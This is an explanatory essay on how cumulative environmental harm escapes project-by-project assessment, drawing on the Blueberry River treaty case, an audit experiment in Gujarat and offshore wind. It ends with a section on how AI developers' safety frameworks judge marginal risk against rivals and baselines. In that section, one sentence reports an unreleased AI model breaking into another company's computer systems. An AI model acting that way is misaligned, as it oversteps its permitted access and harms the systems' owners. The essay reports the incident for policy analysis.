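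These failures matter to the question of authority because the province, unlike a mining company, could have limited all the wells and logging. It also had reasons not to, since oil and gas brought it perhaps $100 million to $175 million a year. In a 2014 note, the Ministry of Forests warned that a regional assessment in the northeast would be "in direct opposition to the Jobs Plan", the government's plan to increase resource extraction. The ministry added that the province had already sold the rights to virtually all the public land in the proposed study area, so few alternatives were left to assess.

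### The remedy and what followed

In June 2021 the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the province had breached the treaty and could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed Blueberry River's rights. It ordered both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects, and suspended the ban for six months while they did so. Existing permits remained valid because Blueberry River had not asked the court to cancel them. The province told companies in the BC Energy Regulator's *BRFN Implementation Agreement Technical Workshop* that the ruling prevented further resource activity, unless justified, on 3.8 million hectares, about 4 per cent of British Columbia.

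Blueberry River First Nation and British Columbia reached an agreement in January 2023 that included a $200 million fund for restoring land and a cap on new disturbance, according to the law firm Fasken (2023). Global News reported that oil and gas companies could disturb no more than 750 new hectares a year. The agreement also set aside 650,000 hectares and limited development until a system for managing cumulative effects was in place, according to TDS Law's *Blueberry River First Nation and British Columbia Sign Implementation Agreement*. Blueberry River was to receive $87.5 million, according to the law firm Bennett Jones's *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC Sign Historic Agreements*. The province gave the cap legal force in the *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023).

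The cap limits new disturbance each year but not the total. At 750 hectares a year, companies could disturb another 15,000 hectares in 20 years, and the total would fall only if people restored land faster than that. Restoration was still under way in July 2026, when the community unveiled an orchard of native plants for old industrial sites, according to Energeticcity.ca's *Blueberry First Nations says native plant orchard to help restore B.C. industry sites* (2026).

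On the panel recorded by Brescia and colleagues, Jennifer Grant of the BC Energy Regulator, which replaced the commission, described the wider changes, including regional planning, fees for disturbance, and offsets, which require a company to restore land elsewhere. But the government has also directed the regulator to speed up permits, and companies proposing renewable energy projects still submit their own cumulative assessments.

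### Who should be responsible?

Kennett argued in 1999 that governments should take primary responsibility for managing cumulative effects, and that assessments of single projects should play a smaller part within a regional plan. Companies lack the data and powers to manage these effects, and they answer mainly to their shareholders. They also compete for the same limited room for development and have little reason to share information. Kennett therefore objected when the first Cheviot panel asked the coal company to be the "catalyst" for a regional effort to protect carnivores.

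Kennett also considered two objections to government planning. The first was that people in North America resent being told what to do with their land. Kennett replied that city dwellers already accept zoning, and that many of the main disputes in Canada concern public land. The second was that politics would produce plans that were bad for the environment. Kennett replied that planning is a political choice and should reflect political pressures, as long as those pressures operate in the open.

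*Yahey* makes the second objection look stronger, because the province had authority over all the permits and still let cumulative harm grow. But the province had not done most of what Kennett recommended, which included setting binding limits in advance. The case therefore shows that authority alone isn't enough, though it isn't a fair test of Kennett's whole proposal. The record of regional assessments is better evidence of whether the proposal works.

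Developers generally want to answer only for their own share of the harm. In 1996 the head of the Mining Association of Canada wrote to a federal minister about a proposed diamond mine, asking the government to "deal with only the project at hand" and keep general policy out of the decision. Mullen, Prystay and Yates, writing for the Business Council of British Columbia in *Cumulative and Regional Assessment*, likewise think that project assessments are the wrong place for policy debates that go far beyond one project. They suggest that regional assessments may suit these debates better, though they call the province's experience with land use planning mixed.

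This position is reasonable if a regional plan exists. Without one, nobody answers the question, as Blueberry River found when each agency referred it to another.

Sheila Williams of the Tsawwassen First Nation, near Vancouver, criticised both the Crown (the government) and companies at the 2026 conference. She said the Crown "thinks their role is to keep saying yes to projects". The First Nation wants the Crown to set thresholds, deal with historic damage and help pay for the work. It also wants companies to "stop blaming Crown's mismanagement" and take responsibility for the harm they add. This is one nation's view, and others may divide these responsibilities differently.

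On the same panel, Michael Setterington, a consultant in northern Canada, proposed that governments work with Indigenous communities to set the regional framework and thresholds, while companies manage the effects of their own projects. Companies could accept much of this, but Williams asks more of them because the Tsawwassen First Nation expects each project to bring a net benefit.

A net benefit rule, which requires each company to restore more land than it disturbs, would reduce the total harm even though no company controls the others. In 2018 Blueberry River and the province agreed that some oil and gas companies would restore four hectares for each hectare they disturbed. The commission and the energy ministry left the agreement a year later, after a dispute over whether the rule covered land around the community's reserves, but the commission kept applying the rule in two other areas.

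If the copper company had to restore four times the habitat its mine would take, it would restore 112 square kilometres, and total habitat loss would eventually fall from 40 per cent of the range to about 38. If the airport and the second mine followed the same rule, the three projects would together restore nearly all the habitat lost to the old roads and seismic lines. The forest would take decades to grow back, so total habitat loss would rise first. Somebody would also have to give the companies permission to replant other people's seismic lines, and then stop the next applicant from clearing them again.

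## Is the cause who writes the assessment, or judging projects one at a time?

A company that wants to build a mine usually pays the consultants who assess it, and the regulator usually considers that mine by itself. Either arrangement could explain why so many assessments find little harm. The consultants might understate the harm to suit the client. Or an assessment might find little harm no matter who writes it, because it measures only what one project adds.

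The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is that developers pay the consultants, a government could choose the copper mine's consultants and pay them from a common fund. If the problem is that projects are judged one at a time, that would not help, because the government's consultants would also report that the mine takes 0.6 per cent of the caribou's range, and the regulator would approve it just as readily. Both explanations could be right. Consultants may understate a project's own harm or the cumulative total, and a regulator may excuse a small share of the harm even when the estimates are honest.

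The most rigorous evidence on payment concerns pollution audits, which are simpler documents than impact assessments.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Most of the factories discussed here make textiles. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

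Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different rules would produce more honest reports. Before the study, regulators, auditors and factories all told them that the existing reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they hadn't taken.

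The researchers worked with the pollution board and included all 473 eligible factories in two heavily polluted regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
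- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

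Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the factories under the old rules, which those factories' auditors did not expect. The rechecks showed that the old system was largely corrupt. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the legal limit for airborne dust, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

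| End of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new rules thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely under the new rules to report that a reading met the limit. A few dishonest firms can't explain the result, because the same firms reported differently under different incentives.

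The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower under the new rules. The drop was clearest for water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the board kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories in the old-rules group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings roughly halves it.

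The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But the researchers introduced them at every factory under the new rules at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

### From pollution readings to forecasts

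The Gujarat auditors were reporting emissions that had already occurred. If an auditor writes down 140 when the chimney emits 300, a second person with the same equipment can expose the error within a fortnight. The copper company's consultants have to predict how far caribou will keep from a mine that doesn't exist yet. Choosing 8 kilometres instead of 3 raises the estimated loss sevenfold, but nobody can check either figure until the mine has operated for years. By then other companies will have built roads nearby, and it will be hard to tell which company's work the caribou are avoiding.

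Consultants who want to please a client therefore have less to fear than the auditors did. They also have less need to lie, since they can often choose among several defensible methods, and they may favour the client without noticing. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial.

Other differences suggest that impact assessments may be less biased than the audits were. The pollution board trusted the audits so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality. A large mine's assessment is usually public, and government scientists or hostile neighbours may go through it line by line, as the critics of the Cheviot mine did. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors or other countries' environmental rules. The experiment is good evidence that payment by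 the client can corrupt a technical report and that better incentives can largely fix the problem, but it doesn't show how biased the average impact assessment is.

A government could copy some of the new rules without waiting to see whether forecasts come true, by assigning consultants at random from a qualified list and paying them from a fund to which all applicants contribute. It is unclear whether this would work without the rechecks. Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. A factory could still pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody checked the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business if factories chose them.

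The nearest equivalent of a recheck would be for a second team to redo a random fifth of the assessments. The team could recount the caribou, remap the roads and repeat the arithmetic, which would catch a missing road or a wrong sum. It could also work out how the answer changes if the animals keep 8 kilometres away instead of 3. But it couldn't prove that 3 kilometres was wrong, so a bonus for accuracy would have to wait decades or reward agreement with the second team's opinion.

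Even honest audits would not have limited the total pollution in Gujarat's rivers. Auditors measured biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decays in water, among other things. At factories whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. If all these factories came down to 30 and discharged the same volume of water, the rivers would receive 84 per cent less of this pollution. But if there were then a little more than six times as many factories, the total would return to its original level, even though auditors could truthfully report that every factory complied. Paying auditors differently corrects the readings at each factory, but someone still has to add up the pollution from all of them.

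### What is known about impact assessment consultants

Duinker and Greig think that assessment is meant to protect the environment but in practice is about winning approval. In their experience, many companies care about at least some of the affected wildlife and use the assessment to design a better project. But margins are tight, so companies generally do only what they must to get a favourable decision. Work on cumulative effects is an obvious place to save money, because much of it involves describing other people's projects.

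Noble (2010), in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, similarly writes that the company's goal is to reduce its effects, or at least promise to, until the public and the regulator find them acceptable. Noble quotes colleagues who believe that assessments often serve the company's need for approval instead of assessing cumulative effects.

These are informed opinions about motives, and they fit two kinds of behaviour. A company that only wants to save money will commission a thin study, whose errors could go either way, while one that wants to hide harm will commission a study whose errors mostly make the harm look smaller. It is hard to distinguish the two using the usual reviews of assessment quality. Drayson (2012), in *An Evaluation of Ecological Impact Assessment in England*, reviewed 112 ecological chapters to find out which factors were linked to their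 quality. Such work can identify careless chapters, but how careful a chapter is doesn't show whether it is biased. Drayson also pointed out that nobody had yet studied whether poor chapters lead to poor mitigation.

A direct test would resemble the Gujarat experiment. Two teams of consultants would assess the same project from the same data, one paid by the applicant and the other from a common fund. If the applicant's team consistently reported smaller increments and totals across, say, fifty projects, payment would be the likely reason. The gap between the teams' figures would also measure how much of the understatement changing who pays could remove.

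### Assessments that agencies are responsible for

If payment by applicants were the whole explanation, documents produced under a public agency's responsibility, as in the United States, should be much better.

In *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (1997), Burris, Knox and colleagues reviewed 30 of the short American environmental assessments, covering many types of project. Only 14 (47 per cent) mentioned cumulative impacts, close to the 39 per cent in McCold and Holman's earlier sample. These 14 typically discussed them in words alone, without clear study boundaries or a stated method. McCold and Holman also found, in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, that 19 of their 89 documents dealt with the cumulative impacts on some resources and not others.

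The full impact statements, which are much longer, were better. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* examined 33 and found that practice had improved since 1990 but was still inconsistent and inadequate.

In Canada, where proponents normally write the assessment, Baxter, Ross and Spaling reviewed 12 cumulative effects assessments in 2001. According to Duinker and Greig's summary, the assessors did not distinguish cumulative effects clearly enough from ordinary ones, chose poorly what to include, and did weak analysis and follow-up. British developers also submit their own statements. In *Cumulative effects assessment requirements in selected developed and developing countries*, Olagunju, Appiah and colleagues report that British assessors use terms inconsistently and that their methods lack transparency and robustness. The paper cites a 2002 review by Cooper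 and Sheate as an early example of such complaints.

So the work was poor under both arrangements, but we can't tell from these reviews which was worse. The American reviewers counted how many short documents, mostly about minor projects, mentioned cumulative impacts at all, while the Canadian reviewers judged the quality of a dozen assessments that had to include a cumulative study. The samples were also small, and even if the 30 American documents were a random sample, the true share that mentioned cumulative impacts could be anywhere from about 30 to 64 per cent. None of the reviews measured whether the assessments understated harm.

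The American agencies were not neutral either. An agency that wants to sell timber is the proponent of the logging it assesses, and Duinker and Greig note that public bodies, like companies, have goals that come before the environment. The old rules also let private applicants draft the short documents, and they may have written some of those in the samples. The American reviews therefore count against the idea that private payment is the only cause, but they give little evidence of how much it contributes.

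Since the 2023 amendment, American applicants can prepare full impact statements too, under agency supervision. In principle, researchers could compare these with the statements that agencies prepare. But applicants choose whether to prepare their own, so the two groups will differ in their projects as well as their authors. The government has also withdrawn the general duty to study cumulative impacts, so if statements written after 2023 stop covering them, the change of author may have little to do with it.

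Comparing assessments by the same type of author under different rules is more informative. Private developers write the assessments for British offshore wind farms, and Olagunju and colleagues count these among the better ones because the industry has robust guidance and follows it. They single out the assessment for the Hornsea One wind farm, which explained how its writers compiled the list of other projects, chose the area and period, and decided which projects to drop.

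New Zealand had the opposite experience. In *Dye v Auckland Regional Council* (2002), the Court of Appeal interpreted cumulative effects narrowly, excluding the effects of other activities. Olagunju and colleagues report that many New Zealand assessors just add up the effects of the one project. An assessor who follows the court's interpretation will leave out the effects of neighbouring farms and quarries, regardless of who pays for the assessment.

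Later decisions have cast doubt on how widely the New Zealand ruling applies. In 2017 the country's Environment Court refused permission for a gravel quarry near Christchurch, mainly because it and the existing quarries would together have a significant effect on local people. The court was reviewing a single application, which shows that judging projects one at a time can still account for cumulative harm.

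### When nobody is asked for the total

Duinker and Greig put most of the blame on assessing projects one at a time. They argue that cumulative effects assessment, as practised in Canada, was "doing more damage than good". Because the law required a cumulative study, the public could assume that somebody was protecting the caribou or the fish, but the studies could not do this. Duinker and Greig would ideally replace the studies for single projects with assessments of whole regions.

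This is the judgement of two people with some twenty years in the field, one of them at an environmental consultancy. They say a key reason they offer few examples of bad practice is that they rely on their career experience. Others in the field agree, and ten years later Sinclair and colleagues still found practice inadequate and progress slow. But agreement among specialists who read and cite one another is weaker support than independent measurements would be.

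Noble supplies some of the missing examples. One is a 1,940-square-kilometre area of southwest Saskatchewan with native prairie, active sand dunes and many rare or endangered features. Companies have developed natural gas there since the early 1950s. By the time Noble described it, the area had about 1,500 wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five proposals had gone through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments concluded that the effects were not significant, and none discussed cumulative effects.

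Paid consultants may have biased those five, but that can't explain the assessments nobody wrote. It's unclear how many wells the five included, because a proposal can cover several. The general pattern is clearer, since about 99 per cent of Canada's federal assessments at the time were screenings, the most basic type, which the government used for projects it considered routine. A project got a brief review because its own effects seemed minor, which left no real opportunity to consider how those effects would add to the effects of other projects.

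The proponent in such a case can be a public body. In 2007 Saskatchewan's highways ministry obtained approval to widen about 110 kilometres of highway without any environmental assessment. The permit only required the builders to follow standard guidelines for protecting wetlands and uplands, on the theory that this would make significant effects unlikely. Later research that Noble cites found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly in the construction zone, with about 50 hectares directly affected. Another 458 wetlands, covering 1,115 hectares, lay within 500 metres and were at risk, partly because farmers might drain their land into the new ditches. Not all of those wetlands will necessarily be damaged, but no assessor had examined whether they would be.

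Noble also mentions that people hold rights to more than 100 per cent of the water in at least one of western Canada's major river systems. The authorities that issue the rights could discover this without a forecast by adding them up. The province could likewise have added up the permits in Blueberry River's territory, since it controlled the process from beginning to end.

Noble picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is. They do show that a large total can go unnoticed without a consultant slanting the findings. Payment by the applicant may still make the problem worse, and given the Gujarat case, it would be surprising if it never did.

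### Would a regional assessment find more?

One way to isolate the effect of judging projects one at a time is to compare project assessments with a regional assessment of the same place. The five findings of "not significant" in southwest Saskatchewan, an area full of wells and roads, nearly allow this comparison. But the number of wells measures activity rather than harm, and, as with the sixty copper mines, a large regional total doesn't prove that any of the five increments was wrong. Researchers would have to compare assessments of the same valued component and check what total, if any, each project's assessment reported.

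Comparing predictions with outcomes is hard because a prediction can be too low for different reasons. Suppose an assessor predicts that 40 per cent of a range will be disturbed, and surveyors find 50 per cent twenty years later. The assessor may have left out foreseeable projects, or the government may have approved new ones that were unforeseeable. To tell which happened, researchers need the original list of projects and regular surveys afterwards. Baxter, Ross and Spaling found that follow-up was one of the weaknesses in Canada.

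Some evidence suggests that a wider scope isn't enough by itself. Therivel and Ross found that assessors of broad British plans struggled with scale just as assessors of Canadian projects did. In New Zealand, regional authorities must plan for the effects of land use, including cumulative ones. Olagunju and colleagues found that these authorities' plans usually mention cumulative effects but imply that decisions on individual projects will be enough to deal with them. If the project assessor then leaves cumulative effects to the regional plan, nobody assesses them.

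Australia has tried to change both the author's incentives and the scope of the assessment. Companies that want to extract gas from coal seams or open large coal mines must consider their effect on water together with that of other developments. The company still writes the assessment, but an independent committee of scientists reviews it and advises the environment minister. Olagunju and colleagues consider this a strength, but they also report that assessments for coal seam gas are still particularly poor at defining the period they cover and at considering climate change, so outside review has not solved the problem of study boundaries.

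The state of Queensland goes further by designating "cumulative management areas", where the combined effect on groundwater is regularly predicted and reported. The industry pays for most of this system, so applicants' money can fund an assessment of the total effect if the rules require one. Olagunju and colleagues praise the arrangement's clarity but think it gives relatively weak protection to the plants and animals that depend on the groundwater.

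Duinker and Greig propose that governments assess each region, following natural borders such as watersheds, and recover the cost from the companies that later use the results. Small projects would no longer need their own cumulative study, while large ones would compare their effects with the regional findings. They concede that abolishing the existing duty was politically unrealistic, and that Canada had too few regional plans to replace it. Regional studies would also face the same shortages of data and money as project studies, but on a larger scale. Canada's 2019 law allows regional assessments, but only if the environment minister chooses to order them, and it gives no guidance on how later project assessments should use the results.

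### Assessments that overstate the total

Assessments can also overstate harm, even when a developer pays for them. The most likely examples are in British offshore wind, where a developer may seek permission years before choosing its turbines. It therefore describes a range of possible designs and assesses the one that would do the most damage. An engineering consultancy wrote the *Cumulative Impact Assessment Guidelines* for such wind farms with RenewableUK, the wind industry's trade body.

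Suppose ten wind farms each have permission for 100 turbines, and each turbine would kill two seabirds a year. The worst case is 2,000 deaths a year. The developers then install only 60 larger turbines at each farm, and each turbine kills 2.5 birds a year, so the actual toll is 1,500. An assessor for an eleventh wind farm who adds up the permitted designs will overstate the existing harm by a third.

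Cautious assumptions at several steps multiply the overestimate. If the assessor also assumes 50 per cent too many birds in the area and a 50 per cent too high chance that a bird hits a blade, the estimate rises to 2,000 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4,500. Each assumption might be reasonable by itself, but the result is three times the actual toll. A regulator with a limit of 3,000 deaths would turn down a wind farm that the bird population could have tolerated.

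Developers have a good reason to accept such figures for their own projects, because permission based on a smaller design might not cover the turbines they eventually want to buy. The rules for describing an unfinished design can therefore give an applicant a financial interest in a high estimate. Later applicants bear part of the burden, because the first ten developers have little reason to give up the 500 deaths they are permitted but don't cause.

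These numbers are invented, and only counts at working wind farms could show how far real totals are overstated. Worst-case designs also don't correct for anything the assessor leaves out. If the eleventh developer's consultants counted just six of the ten wind farms, the permitted designs would add up to 1,200 deaths, fewer than the 1,500 that actually occur. Regulators can reduce both errors by keeping a public list of every permitted wind farm and replacing each worst case with the real design once the turbines are built.

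## Do AI developers face the same incentives when they assess their own models' marginal risk?

A company that builds a powerful AI model usually tests it for dangerous abilities, writes up the results and decides whether to release it. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

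Absolute risk is the total risk from one model or from all models together. Marginal risk is how much one model changes the risk relative to a stated baseline, like the copper mine's increment of 0.6 per cent. A developer that looks only at marginal risk could find that each of its models adds little, which it has a commercial reason to welcome, even as the total keeps rising.

### Why developers measure the difference

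Absolute risk is very hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and nobody has a record of AI-assisted ones from which to calculate a rate. The difference a model makes is easier to measure. Suppose researchers give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of a dangerous one. Half can use only internet search, and the other half can also use the model. If 10 people succeed in the first group and 25 in the second, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. This shows what the model adds to a search engine, though it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

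A developer can also use the difference to see what its decision would change. If every good library already holds the same information, withholding the model protects few people. Duinker and Greig made the same argument for comparing the future if a project goes ahead with the future if it doesn't.

The argument matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall them after release. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, among the works that helped spread the concept of marginal risk in AI. Other industries used the concept earlier. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones.

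A marginal risk assessment depends heavily on its baseline. A developer can compare its model with human experts, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and object mainly to the comparison with competitors. By analogy, they doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers.

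### Which harms and models count

An AI developer sets the scope of its risk assessment by choosing a list of harms and a rule for which models to test, much as a mining company's consultants do by drawing a line on a map.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of AI capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a slow harm that people could still repair would not qualify, even if it reached millions of users. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means, and they don't trigger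 the framework's strictest rules.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying. A year later, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union and does cover "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes its work on that risk as exploratory, but the change suggests that the scope of an assessment can widen when the developer is not the only one setting it.

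The second document also sets a lower bar for severity, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage "arising from a single incident". A model that contributed to one death in each of 1,000 separate incidents would not meet the death threshold, so the bar can miss harms that are individually minor but collectively significant.

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, but it tests an incremental update only if the model's abilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly. It ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a new version adapted from a model that it judged to be below the danger threshold. A long series of modest updates could therefore add up to a large change, much as the Diavik mine grew through amendments. Because the thresholds stay fixed, a full test would reveal the accumulated change whenever someone ran one.

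The period an assessment covers matters too, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. For its most capable models in Europe, it decides every six months whether to update its risk report, but it won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

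*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An assessor cannot measure the marginal risk of a misuse that nobody has listed.

### A world with or without today's AI

The damaged baseline has a close counterpart in AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts two ways of measuring what a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline is a world that already has the riskiest models now available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

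Suppose that without modern AI, a certain kind of attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Ten companies then release models one after another. Each model is slightly more capable than the last and raises the chance by half a percentage point. Every company has promised not to release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point.

| Model | Yearly chance of attack after release | Added, post-AI baseline | Added, pre-AI baseline |
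|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3rd | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10th | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

If the companies use the post-AI baseline, all ten keep their promise and the attack becomes six times as likely. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome, in which each model looks safe when judged by the risk it adds, but the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. With the pre-AI baseline, the third company has to stop or add safeguards.

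The pre-AI baseline also has a weakness. If an eleventh model were exactly as capable as the tenth, and its release would not change the chance of an attack, it would still score 5 points, even though blocking it would achieve nothing. So a reader needs both numbers, as the Mackenzie Valley board decided for mines. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high.

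OpenAI uses both baselines in one document. To decide whether a model reaches its "High" threshold for biology, the company compares the model's help to novices with that of tools available in 2021, so rivals' newer models don't affect the result. But those models can affect how much protection OpenAI provides, because its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

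The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the danger of "risk creep", in which many models each add an increase in risk too small to cross any threshold, and the increases compound. The forum is an industry body whose members then included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, so the warning comes from the companies whose policies could cause the problem.

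The forum also gave reasons against using a fixed baseline. A developer that held to the standards of 2023 could fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to keep to those standards without industry-wide rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum did not decide whether the baseline should be fixed, but suggested that common practices would help.

### What the companies wrote about their rivals

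Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. One was Anthropic. These are the other five, as the policies stood in October 2025:

| Developer | What it wrote | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Could "adjust accordingly" its safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones | Required safeguards |
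| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security | Recommended security |
| Meta | A model is critical only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Risk rating |
| Microsoft | Considers "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models | Capability rating |
| Amazon | Asks about "uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Capability rating |

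The evidence is much stronger for some of these companies than for others. Amazon gives internet search as its only example of an existing tool, and Williams and colleagues infer that other AI models might also count. Microsoft explicitly includes other models, but as one factor in judging how dangerous its own model is. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that a rival's weaker protection could lead them to reduce their own.

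OpenAI's clause also has the most conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That is looser than the clause, which allows weaker safeguards only under these conditions.

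Google DeepMind has tightened one part of its wording and loosened another. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept the argument that some protections have much less social value if only one company applies them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in February it also compared its models with widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September it compared them with public models that had weaker security. The earlier comparison is a better reason to relax protections, because it at least requires the other model to have done no known harm.

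Meta's test raises the same problem as the ten impassable dams. If two models could each enable the same attack, it would still occur if either one were absent, so neither is critical if the test is read literally. The second developer could point to the first model to argue that its own isn't critical, and once both models were available, the first developer could make the same argument. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

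They also give a legal reason why this defence may fail. A worker might spend a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without that mine. Courts in some places would hold every owner liable anyway. A developer that had recognised a risk, protected against it and then weakened the protection would also struggle to call the harm unforeseeable.

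These policies change often. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's September version, and the company updated that announcement in April 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI for the first time rated one of its models "Critical", the highest level, for its ability to attack computer systems. The clause on rivals applies to models at that level, so its wording in the new version matters more than it did in 2025. OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties has no such clause.

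### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues divide the case for weaker safeguards into three steps. A company has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough to cross a threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the company were right 80 per cent of the time at each step, and its errors were independent, it would be right on all three only about half the time.

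At the first step, the company may overestimate the rival's model. Public claims about a model can be incomplete or exaggerated, and developers use tests that aren't comparable. A company can be uncertain even about its own model. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Developers have sometimes tested one another's models, which can help, but one round of testing doesn't give a company ongoing access to what its competitors are building.

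At the second step, the company may underestimate the rival's safeguards. Developers keep some of them secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's responses. Different techniques may also provide the same protection. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

An AI developer that lacks information about its rivals may overestimate the danger of their models, which makes the total risk look too large and its own contribution small by comparison. Missing information had the opposite effect around the Cheviot mine, because leaving out a rival's mine makes the total look too small. Both errors favour the developer, and Williams and colleagues think that competitive pressure and ordinary bias could push AI companies towards overestimating their rivals' danger.

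The third step depends on how people who want to do harm would respond. Suppose five companies each receive 1,000 harmful requests. Four have safeguards that block 99 per cent, and the fifth blocks only 80 per cent. The four then relax their safeguards to block 81 per cent, which is still more than the fifth blocks.

| What the users of the four careful companies do | Requests that succeed before | Requests that succeed after |
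|---|---|---|
| All switch to the weakest model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half switch | 620 | 980 |
| None switch | 240 | 960 |

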